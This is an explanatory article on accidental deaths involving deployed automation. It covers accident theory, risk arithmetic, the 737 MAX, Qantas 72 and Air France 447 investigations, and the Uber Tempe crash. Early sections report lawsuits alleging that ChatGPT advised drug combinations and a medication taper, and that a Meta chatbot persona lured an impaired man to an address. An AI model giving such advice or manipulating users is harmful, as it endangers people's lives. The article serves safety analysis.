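# Accidental Deaths from Errors and Unforeseen Interactions in Deployed AI Systems

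## What counts as an accidental death, and how the risk is expressed

Accidental deaths from AI systems are unintended deaths to which the behaviour of deployed software contributed. The software may steer a car, control part of a flight, set a dose or answer a question about medicine. Some of these deaths follow a rare fault, some follow a situation that no designer anticipated, and some happen even though every part worked as specified. The software need not use machine learning. A fairly simple flight-control program, acting on false sensor readings, pushed down the noses of the two Boeing 737 MAX airliners that crashed in 2018 and 2019. Engineers, statisticians and regulators estimate how often such deaths happen and how many people one failure can kill, and their estimates depend a good deal on what they agree to count.

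### Which systems

A deployed AI system is software in real use that perceives, decides or acts with some independence. Any learned model is only part of it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) also includes the data, the surrounding software, the people who oversee the system and its links to other systems, because a capable model can still do harm when one of those changes. There is no agreed line between AI and other software. The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms, instead accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules, as described in its *Defining an “AI Incident”*.

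That uncertainty is one reason to study the records of older, rule-based automation (autopilots, dosing software, industrial controllers) alongside those of machine learning. Many current products combine the two. An automated car may recognise a pedestrian with a learned model and then brake according to a rule that an engineer wrote. A better reason is that the older records are good. Investigators have examined aviation accidents in detail for decades, and airlines count their flights. Supervising a machine that is nearly always right is also much the same task in a cockpit as in a car.

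The comparison is weaker when it comes to explaining why the software acted as it did. As Pan and colleagues point out, the expert systems of earlier decades reasoned with rules that people could inspect, whereas a generative model reasons through a partly random process, and the steps it prints may not be the ones that led to its answer. An engineer can find a bad rule, correct it and test the correction, but a learned model that misses a pedestrian in unusual light has no single faulty line to fix. Pilots also train for their aircraft and fly in controlled airspace, while cars and chatbots are used by and around the general public, and a model update can make earlier evidence out of date. Lessons about how people and machines fail together probably carry over fairly well from the older systems, but failure rates do not.

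### Which deaths

An accidental death is one that neither the operator, the maker nor the user intended, and to which the system's behaviour contributed. Intent is the main criterion, as it is on death certificates. The *manner of death* entry in the forensic lexicon of NIST, the US standards institute, lists the usual categories as accident, homicide, natural, suicide and undetermined. The coroner of Clark County, Ohio, quotes definitions from the National Association of Medical Examiners. An accident is a fatal injury or poisoning with little or no evidence of intent to harm. Suicide requires an intentional act against oneself. Homicide requires a volitional act by another person to cause fear, harm or death, though not necessarily a wish to kill. The definition of accidental death used here therefore excludes deaths from sabotage, murder with a chatbot's help, suicide, and the killing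 of a weapon's chosen target.

Deaths after conversations with chatbots can be hard to classify under this scheme, but some clearly fall outside it because the user intended a death, whatever part the software played. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* concerns a mother who alleges that the design of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, led to her daughter's suicide. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) report on a lawsuit over a man who had months of conversations with ChatGPT and then killed his mother, who had never used it.

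Others look like accidents. Sam Nelson, aged 19, died in May 2025 after combining alcohol, the sedative Xanax and kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. According to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026), his parents say that ChatGPT encouraged him to take the Xanax for nausea from the kratom, an account in which nobody intended his death.

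The death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, in February 2026 is harder to classify. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that her parents allege ChatGPT designed the schedule by which she tapered her seizure medication. Her daily dose fell from 400 milligrams to zero, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). No court has yet tested the claim that this contributed to her death. The medical examiner found sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, according to the family's law firm, cited in Colliander's *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (2026). A certifier might well record that as a natural death because it comes from disease, and a search of death certificates for accidents would then miss it.

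Thongbue Wongbandue's death is harder to classify because sources describe the chatbot's part in it differently. He was 76 and cognitively impaired, and he fell while hurrying to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot persona that had given him an address in New York. He died three days later. His family shared the transcripts with Reuters, whose story RNZ (2025) carried; Meta declined to comment on the death. The fall was an accident on any ordinary reading. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1180* (2025) describes the chatbot's link to the death as alleged. *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025), an entry in the OECD's automatically labelled monitor of news stories, describes the death as a direct consequence of the system's outputs.

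In each of these three cases, a person's own decision came between the chatbot's words and the death, and much of the public evidence comes from the family's side. Trained certifiers disagree about more familiar cases too. *Mind your manners. Part II* (1997) reports that 198 medical examiners and coroners varied widely in how they classified 23 typical but often controversial death scenarios. They would presumably also disagree about a deluded user who walks into traffic expecting no harm.

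The word "incident" can cover a death in the OECD's AI terminology, but in aviation it means something less serious than an accident. It is often a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. US aviation rules, in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), reserve "accident" for events with death, serious injury or substantial damage, and count an injury as fatal if the person dies within 30 days. The AI Incident Database gives a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out as an example of an aviation incident. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which a system "directly or indirectly leads to" actual harm, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

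### How systems fail

Four kinds of failure recur in the accident literature. The examples below are invented and concern driverless forklifts in a warehouse.

| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Component fault | One part breaks or computes wrongly | A cable cracks, the forward sensor goes dead, and the forklift hits a worker |
| Edge case | A rare situation arises that the designers did not foresee or test adequately | A worker kneels under a reflective sheet, and the vision software classes the shape as floor |
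| Unforeseen interaction | Parts, software, people and surroundings combine to do harm, even when each part works as specified | A forklift stops for a pedestrian, as specified, in a doorway where a fire door is about to close; smoke gets through and kills someone |
| Common-cause failure | One cause disables several parts or machines that people had assumed to fail independently | Low sun blinds both the main camera and its backup |

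Deaths often fit more than one row. If every forklift in a fleet runs the same learned model, an edge case for one is an edge case for all, and so also a common cause. Pan and colleagues give an example of an interaction in maintenance work, where software retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. An inspector who examined each part separately might find nothing broken.

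### Three accounts of how accidents arise

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, that some systems will produce accidents however carefully people run them. These systems have two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that their parts affect one another in ways operators cannot see or did not expect. The second is tight coupling, which means that one event follows another so fast, and with so little slack, that nobody can step in. In a loosely coupled warehouse, somebody would have time to notice the forklift in the doorway and move it. When a system has both properties, small failures will eventually combine. Perrow would predict that accidents in such systems never fall to zero and seldom repeat exactly, and that extra safety devices sometimes make matters worse because each device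 adds interactions of its own.

James Reason, a psychologist, was more hopeful about defences. In *Human Error* (1990) and later work, he came to picture them as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. Mistakes on the day open some of the holes, and decisions about staffing or design may have left others there for years. Harm gets through only when the holes line up. If this view is right, there should be many near misses for every death, with the same holes visible in both, and adding a defence should help. If three defences each miss one hazard in 100, and miss them independently, one hazard in a million gets through. But if the defences are not independent and a single cause opens all three holes, the figure may be closer to one in 100. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents that run the same model tend to fail together, so multiplying their separate reliabilities gives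 too optimistic an answer.

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a problem of control rather than of component failure. A system stays safe as long as its controllers, human or automatic, enforce certain constraints, such as keeping fire doors clear. To do this, a controller needs feedback and an accurate picture of the process it controls. Accidents follow when that picture no longer matches the process, or when nobody is responsible for enforcing a constraint. The controller may then fail to act, do something harmful in the circumstances, or act at the wrong moment or for the wrong length of time. Leveson would predict deaths in systems whose components all pass their tests, and she would expect little benefit from making those components more reliable. She would also expect trouble after a change of use, staff or software.

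An investigator can usually explain a death afterwards in any of these ways, so hindsight about one accident does not help to choose between them. The accounts differ on remedies. Reason would normally welcome a second, independent alarm on the fire door, Perrow would worry about what else the alarm might set off, and Leveson would want to know whether it reaches anyone who can move the forklift. Accident rates before and after such a change, across many warehouses, could help to decide between the accounts.

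### Expected deaths

Risk combines how probable an event is with how severe its consequences are. For deaths, the basic formula is:

Expected deaths = exposure × failure rate × chance that a failure kills × deaths per fatal event

An analyst can estimate expected deaths by multiplying four terms: exposure, the failure rate, the share of failures that kill anyone, and the average number of deaths per fatal failure. Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could occur, such as miles, flight hours or patients treated. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure. Because some kinds of failure are fatal more often than others, the analyst does this calculation for each kind and adds the results.

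If a fleet has 50,000 machines that each run 4,000 hours a year, it runs 200 million hours a year in total. At one fault per 10 million hours, the fleet has 20 faults a year. If one fault in 20 kills one person, the expected number of deaths is one a year.

That figure is an average. If fatal events arrive independently and at a steady rate, about 37 per cent of years will pass without a death and about 8 per cent will bring three or more, so one year without deaths is weak evidence of safety. The average can also hide rare events that kill many people. Suppose that 99 in every 100 fatal events kill one person and the other kills 101. The mean rises to two deaths per event and the expected toll to two a year, though most years look exactly as before. Pan and colleagues consider this pattern common in AI agents, where most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic.

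A common cause changes the pattern of faults more than their average number. Twenty faults every year and 200 faults on one day every tenth year give the same expected deaths, if each fault is equally likely to kill. But in the second case, a company that had gone nine years without a fault would have estimated its failure rate as zero. "Failure" in the formula must also include hazardous behaviour that occurs when no part has broken. An engineer who counted only broken parts would miss the forklift in the doorway.

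### Involvement, cause and net effect

Suppose that six people die in a year in crashes involving a fleet of automated delivery vans. Investigators conclude that the vans' behaviour contributed to two of the deaths; in the other four, speeding drivers hit vans that were operating correctly. Human drivers covering the same miles on the same roads would have killed nine people in crashes. The vans were therefore involved in six deaths and contributed to two, and there were three fewer deaths than there would have been with human drivers.

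The net figure compares the six deaths with the human benchmark of nine, which is the number expected if people did the same task in comparable conditions. The benchmark is always an estimate, since nobody can observe crashes that did not happen. Comparing only the two caused deaths with the nine would make the vans look safer than they are, because the nine also include crashes in which the van's driver was blameless. The two caused deaths still matter when there is a net saving, because somebody might have removed their causes, and the people who died are not, in general, the people who would have died otherwise.

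A death is usually said to be caused by an AI system if it would not have happened without the system's behaviour. This is a loose standard, because an inattentive driver or a missing barrier can also meet it in the same crash. Public records often lack the information needed to apply it. In *Death by AI*, a survey of fatal incidents in public databases, Tuovinen found many Tesla crashes for which it was unclear whether the car's Autopilot feature was on.

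### Levels of driving automation

For road vehicles, one has to know who or what was driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the standard vocabulary and defines six levels of driving automation.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over when the system cannot cope |
|---|---|---|---|
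| 0 | Human | Human | Human |
| 1 | Human, with the system doing one of the two | Human | Human |
| 2 | System | Human | Human |
| 3 | System, under stated conditions | System | Human, on request |
| 4 | System, under stated conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, which perform the complete driving task. In Level 2 driver assistance, the car steers and brakes, but a human must watch throughout and be ready to take over. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 feature, and Waymo's driverless taxis operate at Level 4. The level describes the feature in use, so one car can run at different levels on the same trip. After a fatal crash at Level 2, there is nearly always a question about what the human was doing, so it is much harder to determine what caused the crash than whether the system was involved.

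No single kind of evidence supplies every term of the formula. Investigations of individual deaths in aviation and on the road, and case reports on medical software and devices, can show how a failure killed someone but not how often to expect it. Incident databases hold many more cases but usually don't record exposure, and Pan and colleagues stress that a count without exposure is not a rate. Rates per mile and per flight do account for exposure, though statistical theory limits what anyone can infer from few deaths or none. For failures too rare to have been seen yet, engineers combine the probabilities of smaller events in risk models, and researchers provoke failures in experiments and simulations. Data on severity supply the last term, the number of people who die in a fatal failure.

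## Aviation accident investigations

When an airliner crashes, investigators may spend years working out what happened, and they usually publish their findings. The reports on the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, trace one small flight-control function from its design to the last seconds of each flight.

### How an investigation works

Under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the country where an aircraft crashed leads the investigation, and other countries with a stake or useful skills take part. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, therefore led the investigation of Lion Air Flight 610. Australia appointed a representative to the investigation, according to the ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*.

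Two recorders supply most of the evidence about a flight's last minutes. The flight data recorder stores instrument readings and control movements, and the cockpit voice recorder stores speech and sounds. *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB), describes how this evidence was recovered after the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. Searchers found both recorders the next day. Investigators from France's accident bureau, the BEA, inspected the memory boards under a microscope and then copied more than 73 hours of flight data and two hours of sound.

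Investigators align these records with radar tracks and radio calls to build a timeline, but they have to infer some events. The MAX's flight recorder had no channel for MCAS, the function central to both crashes. EAIB inferred that MCAS was running whenever the autopilot was off, the flaps were retracted, and the flight computer was moving the tail in the nose-down direction at 0.27 degrees a second. If the computer sent this command and the tail stayed still, a pilot must have switched off the electric motor that moves it. This method can miss up to six seconds of invalid data in a reading stored once a second.

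Investigators also examine wreckage, maintenance logs and training files and run simulator trials, then list the contributing factors. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) defines these as actions, omissions, events or conditions without which the accident would have been less likely or less severe. It lists nine for the Lion Air crash in chronological order, without ranking them. KNKT's chairman, Soerjanto Tjahjono, told reporters that avoiding any one of the nine might have prevented the crash, according to Antara News.

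Under Annex 13, the sole aim of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, and investigators do not apportion blame or liability. This makes people more likely to talk candidly, but it also means that the list of factors does not show a court, or anyone else, how far each party was responsible. KNKT warns that its reports may mislead if people use them for any purpose other than safety.

### Why Boeing added MCAS

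The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. During design, Boeing found that the engines and their casings would change how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Certification rules do not allow the control column to become easier to pull back as a stall approaches, and the MAX would probably not have met this requirement.

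Boeing's remedy combined aerodynamic changes with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. According to KNKT, it also kept the MAX similar enough to the previous model that pilots did not need simulator training to switch.

MCAS could act only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack was high. It then moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds. A pilot could interrupt it with the electric trim switch, which pilots normally use to adjust the stabiliser. Releasing the switch reset MCAS, and if the measured angle was still high five seconds later, it acted again. FAA (2020), the US regulator's review of the aircraft, explains that each command started from the stabiliser's current position.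 Several commands could therefore add up until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the column, either because they weren't strong enough or because the column could move no further.

The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose and two flight control computers, which alternated from one flight to the next. The active computer used only the sensor on its own side and did not compare the two readings, so one faulty sensor could activate MCAS.

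On a 737, pulling back on the column normally stops any electric command that is pushing the nose down. This older safeguard would have defeated MCAS in the situation Boeing built it for, so Boeing also disabled the cut-off while MCAS was operating. A pilot who pulled back by instinct therefore did not stop MCAS from pushing the nose down.

### What the safety assessment assumed

Before certification, a manufacturer rates the severity of each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating determines how rare the failure must be and how much analysis the manufacturer must do. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major. KNKT notes that this rating did not require a second sensor or a fault tree, which is a diagram of every combination of events that could produce the failure.

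Boeing based the rating on assumptions about pilots. Following FAA guidance, it assumed that a crew would notice the movement and respond within three seconds by pulling the nose up, then trim away the remaining force. If that failed, Boeing expected the crew to remember the runaway stabiliser procedure and cut off the electric motor. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one because they expected the crew to trim fully each time.

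Boeing tested the failure in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, without the false sensor reading that would cause the movement in service. The test pilots therefore did not get the other alarms that such a reading sets off. MCAS was originally limited to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement, but Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests showed that low-speed flight needed more. The pilots did not try the full 2.5 degrees at low speed in the simulator. Boeing considered that trial unnecessary, in part because it assumed pilots would react within three seconds, before the stabiliser reached the new limit. The trial might have shown that this assumption was wrong.

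Pilots did not know that MCAS existed. In 2016 Boeing proposed leaving it out of the flight crew manual, arguing that it worked in the background and that crews would not expect to encounter it. The FAA agreed to the omission.

### Lion Air Flight 610

In late October 2018 a nearly new Lion Air 737 MAX repeatedly lost the speed and altitude readings on the captain's display. On 28 October an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair firm, Xtra Aerospace, had miscalibrated it the year before. A proper test after installation would have caught the error. The engineer recorded no test values, and KNKT found that the photographs he offered as evidence came from a different aircraft.

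The aircraft flew to Jakarta that evening. At liftoff, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, activated and continued for the whole flight. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The crew switched off the electric trim after 3 minutes and 40 seconds, during which MCAS activated 12 times. They then flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand. In the aircraft's log, they described some of the faults but did not mention the stick shaker or that they had switched off the electric trim. Engineers in Jakarta had too little information to find the faulty sensor, and the next crew had no warning.

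That crew took off on the morning of 29 October. The stick shaker started at once. Because the computers use the angle of attack to correct other readings, the same sensor also made the captain's speed and altitude readings wrong, and warnings appeared for both. A light for pressure in the control-feel system also came on. The pilots got no alert that their two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing had meant that alert to be standard, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge.

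MCAS first activated as the flaps retracted, and it ran for about ten seconds. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again, which stopped MCAS, though nothing on the voice recorder suggests that he knew why. More than two minutes later the flaps were retracted again without discussion, and MCAS resumed. KNKT's timeline lists 21 activations over about the next five minutes. The captain trimmed the nose back up each time and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet.

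Meanwhile the first officer was searching the handbook for a checklist on unreliable airspeed, which was a reasonable response to the warnings but did not address the stabiliser. The controller, who knew only that the flight had a "flight control problem", gave the crew eight heading changes. The captain then asked the first officer to take over, without mentioning how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed in bursts of one to four seconds, while MCAS ran for up to eight seconds at a time. Soon he was pulling on the column with 103 pounds of force, above the 75 pounds that certification rules allow. The aircraft hit the Java Sea about a minute after the handover, killing all 189 people on board.

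### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to give crews a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Its central step was to switch off the electric trim.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa. Seconds later, the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one stayed near 15. The stick shaker started and the captain's speed and altitude readings became wrong, much as they had on the Lion Air flight. This aircraft also lacked the optional angle-of-attack gauge, so the pilots got no alert that the two sensors disagreed. About a minute later the crew retracted the flaps, and MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. After MCAS activated a second time, the first officer suggested switching off the electric trim, and the captain agreed. A third MCAS command did not move the stabiliser, which confirms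 that they had switched off the trim.

The aircraft was still badly out of trim. The engines had stayed near take-off power, and the aircraft soon exceeded its speed limit. Both pilots pulled on the control column. The first officer tried to turn the trim wheel by hand, as the procedure required, and told the captain that it was not working. Air loads on the tail make the wheel much harder to turn at high speed.

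The recorder shows that the pilots made brief electric trim inputs about two and a half minutes after the switch-off. By EAIB's own rules of inference, these inputs were possible only if the switches were back on. Five seconds after the last input, MCAS acted for a fourth time. The nose dropped, and about 20 seconds later the aircraft dived into a field at about 500 knots. All 157 people on board died.

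### Which links were faults

Few of the links in either chain were broken parts.

| Link | Flight | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The left sensor gave a false reading | Both | Component fault |
| Checks after repair and installation missed it | Lion Air | Missed defence |
| MCAS acted on one sensor | Both | Design weakness; the software did what Boeing specified |
| The sensor-disagreement alert was missing | Both | Software fault |
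| One sensor set off several alarms, which hid the stabiliser problem | Both | Common cause and interaction |
| Brief trimming by the pilots reset MCAS, which acted again | Both | Interaction of software and crew |
| The log omitted the stick shaker and the switch-off | Lion Air | Interaction between organisations |
| High speed made hand trimming fail | Ethiopian | Interaction of procedure and aircraft |

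Investigators disagree about why the sensor on the Ethiopian aircraft gave a false reading. Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau attributes it to an electrical fault, while its US counterpart attributes it to the impact of an object, probably a bird, that knocked off the sensor's vane (NTSB, 2023). In either case, a single part failed, as such parts occasionally do on any airliner. On earlier 737s, a similar failure shook the control column and produced confusing readings. On this aircraft, MCAS also responded to the false reading by moving the stabilizer on the tail.

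Leveson's account of accidents fits these crashes well because a controller with an inaccurate model of the process issued commands that were harmful in the circumstances. Reason's Swiss cheese model better describes the maintenance history, in which a repair shop, an installation test and a log entry each offered a chance to stop the sequence of events.

### Two Airbus cases

A second sensor would have helped on the MAX, but extra sensors do not guarantee safety. The Airbus A330 has three units that supply air data to its flight computers. On 7 October 2008, one of these units on Qantas Flight 72 from Singapore to Perth began sending brief false spikes in its readings, including angle of attack. To filter out such spikes, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds when one value departed sharply from the others, then went back to the current one. According to the Australian Transport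 Safety Bureau's final report (2011), two spikes came just far enough apart that the second was present when the holding period ended. The computers treated it as valid and pitched the aircraft down hard.

This happened twice within three minutes. People not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling, and 119 of the 315 on board were injured, though nobody died. The designers had tested the filter against spikes but had not foreseen that timing. Airbus A330s and A340s had flown more than 28 million hours, and investigators knew of no other case in which the weakness had affected an aircraft's path. A realistic programme of test flights would probably not have found it. The bureau never established why the unit emitted spikes, but Airbus could still redesign the filter.

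The speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, also an A330, failed together when ice crystals blocked them on 1 June 2009, as the aircraft was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The French BEA's final report (2012) describes how the autopilot disconnected, as designed, and the controls reverted to a mode without the usual automatic stall protection. Valid speed readings returned within about a minute, but by then the pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up and the aircraft had climbed steeply, losing speed until it stalled. The crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft fell into the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

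The crew's handling played a larger part here than in the MAX crashes, because nothing was pushing the aircraft towards disaster after the autopilot disconnected. But the automation affected what the pilots perceived. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. It stopped later, when the measured speed fell so low that the computers treated it as invalid, and it could start again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

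The case also shows how much investigators depend on flight recorders, which searchers did not recover from the seabed until 2011. Until then, the BEA had a set of automatic maintenance messages, from which it could tell that the speed readings had disagreed but not how the pilots had responded.

### Pilot error or design error

People disagreed about how much the crews' actions contributed to the MAX crashes. Those who emphasise piloting can point to the flight from Denpasar, on which an ordinary airline crew met the same fault, used an existing procedure and landed. The FAA had publicised that procedure four months before the Ethiopian crash, but Ethiopian's pilots left the engines near take-off power and apparently switched the electric trim back on. On the flight from Jakarta, the first officer struggled to find a checklist, and instructors had noted similar difficulties in his training.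 The captain might have saved the aircraft by telling him to keep trimming.

The US NTSB thought Ethiopia's EAIB had paid too little attention to human performance. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces EAIB's conclusion that the probable cause was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS due to a false sensor reading. When EAIB left the US comments out of its final report, NTSB published them itself, which NTSB (2022) calls unusual. France's BEA also issued separate comments, according to Flightradar24. John Lauber, a former member of the US board, argued in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* that if investigators look only at Boeing, nobody learns why the crew failed to act effectively, and the next crew may fail in the same way.

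Those who blame the design reply that Boeing relied on pilots to react in ways they did not. Even the successful crew took minutes, while the assessment had allowed seconds. Their captain had also discussed the sensor replacement with the engineer before departure, and he could ask off-duty colleagues on board for help. The checklist for a runaway stabiliser described continuous movement, but MCAS moved the stabiliser, stopped when a pilot trimmed, and then moved it again. BloombergQuint's *On Malfunctioning Max, Captain Had the Flu and Copilot Was a Sub* reports that Lion Air, in its submission to KNKT, called criticism of its pilots "misplaced" because it ignored the circumstances they were in. In Ethiopia, the crew did switch off the trim but then could not turn the trim wheel.

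This side also blames causes other than the software. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, attributes the crashes to faulty technical assumptions, a lack of transparency among Boeing's managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. Boeing and the FAA had suggested that the aircraft complied with the regulations. The staff replied that if a compliant model could crash twice in five months, the regulations were at fault.

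The two positions are compatible as causal claims, because better flying and better software could each have prevented the crashes. They conflict mainly as advice on prevention, where the design argument is stronger. Two of the three crews known to have faced the fault on a MAX lost their aircraft, and no airline can select only the pilots who would have coped. The FAA took much the same view. Its review required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure must not depend on how quickly a crew carries out an emergency procedure. Boeing says that in the revised software MCAS acts only if both sensors agree, acts only once, and never moves the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the column. The FAA also required new training, which at least partly addressed Lauber's concern.

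### What a detailed case can establish

A good investigation can establish a mechanism with great confidence from a single accident. Flight data showed that one false reading could set off MCAS repeatedly, and engineers could trace the logic behind it. Such a finding applies to every aircraft that runs the same software, and it can lead engineers to failures that have not yet happened. While reviewing the redesigned system, Boeing and the FAA found another, extremely unlikely computer fault that would have required a pilot to act quickly, and Boeing added a monitor to catch it.

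KNKT tried to estimate how often the mechanism will occur. About 250 MAX aircraft had flown some 2,000 hours each, or 500,000 flight hours in total, with one sensor failure. Since each aircraft has two sensors, that is one failure per million sensor-hours. Boeing's records for the whole 737 fleet, however, contained 25 stick-shaker activations during or shortly after take-off, mostly from sensor failures, in more than 240 million flight hours. That is about one per 10 million flight hours, roughly a twentieth of the MAX rate per flight hour. The MAX figure is based on a single failure, caused by a bad repair, so it can't show which rate is more accurate for the MAX. Estimating a crash rate would also require knowing how many crews would recover, a number that the FAA had to assume when it forecast further MAX crashes after the Lion Air accident.

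Crash reports are a poor source for that number because they leave out most of the recoveries. If 99 crews in 100 caught a failure, an archive of fatal accidents would include only the crew that didn't, and a reader might conclude that crews never cope. The flight from Denpasar is documented in such detail because the same aircraft crashed the next morning. The captain of the Denpasar flight had reported disagreeing speed and altitude readings but not the stick shaker, and the airline's duty manager treated the report as a routine technical problem. Under KNKT's criteria, the flight was a serious incident that required an investigation. If the sensor had been replaced overnight, later flights would eventually have overwritten the data, and the only record of a successful recovery from repeated MCAS commands might have been a vague entry in a maintenance log.

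## Investigations of deaths involving automated driving

Few road crashes are investigated as thoroughly as airliner crashes. In the United States, two federal agencies examine some of the road crashes that involve automation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which also investigates air accidents, selects a small number of crashes, determines a probable cause for each and makes recommendations that it cannot enforce. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and looks for defects across whole fleets. Its findings can lead to a recall.

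### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself along a mapped test route, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to supervise it. The road was dry and had street lighting. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data.

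| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Nowhere, or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
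| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Into the car's path; a one-second delay on braking begins |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Into the car's path; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |

The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

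The sensors detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, and the software tracked an object at her position until the crash, but it failed to predict where she would go. It based its predictions on an object's previous positions and a typical goal for that type of object, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the previous positions. It therefore treated Herzberg, who was walking steadily across the road, as a succession of new objects. It initially treated each one as stationary and, if the classification lasted long enough, predicted that it would move along the lane like traffic.

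Correctly classifying her as a pedestrian would have only partly helped. The software assigned the goal of crossing only to pedestrians near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could still infer from a pedestrian's movement that they were crossing, but only if their classification stayed the same for long enough.

Uber knew that pedestrians jaywalked. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and the company trained operators to expect them, using motorised dummies on a closed course. Its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. The software's designers nevertheless did not account for jaywalking.

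### Defences that relied on the operator

When the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds remained before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in such cases, because false alarms could make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. After that second, the car would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gently, even if hard braking could have made the impact less severe.

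Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, which reduced the effect of the delay. A rough calculation from NTSB's figures suggests that if the car had begun braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within that limit, it would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and quadrupled the limit. With both changes, the same calculation gives an impact speed of about 23 mph.

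The Volvo's own emergency brake could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its brake active. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. That result is probably a little optimistic, because Volvo assumed ideal sensors and the car was travelling at about the highest speed at which its system could respond to a pedestrian. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy, the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

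The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards where she had put it. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and did not look up until one second before. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. After introducing a simpler tablet, it gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A colleague in the passenger seat might have seen Herzberg, or at least objected to the operator watching a television show. Uber also had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings. It still caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the 11 months to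 February 2018, so it had reason to suspect a wider problem.

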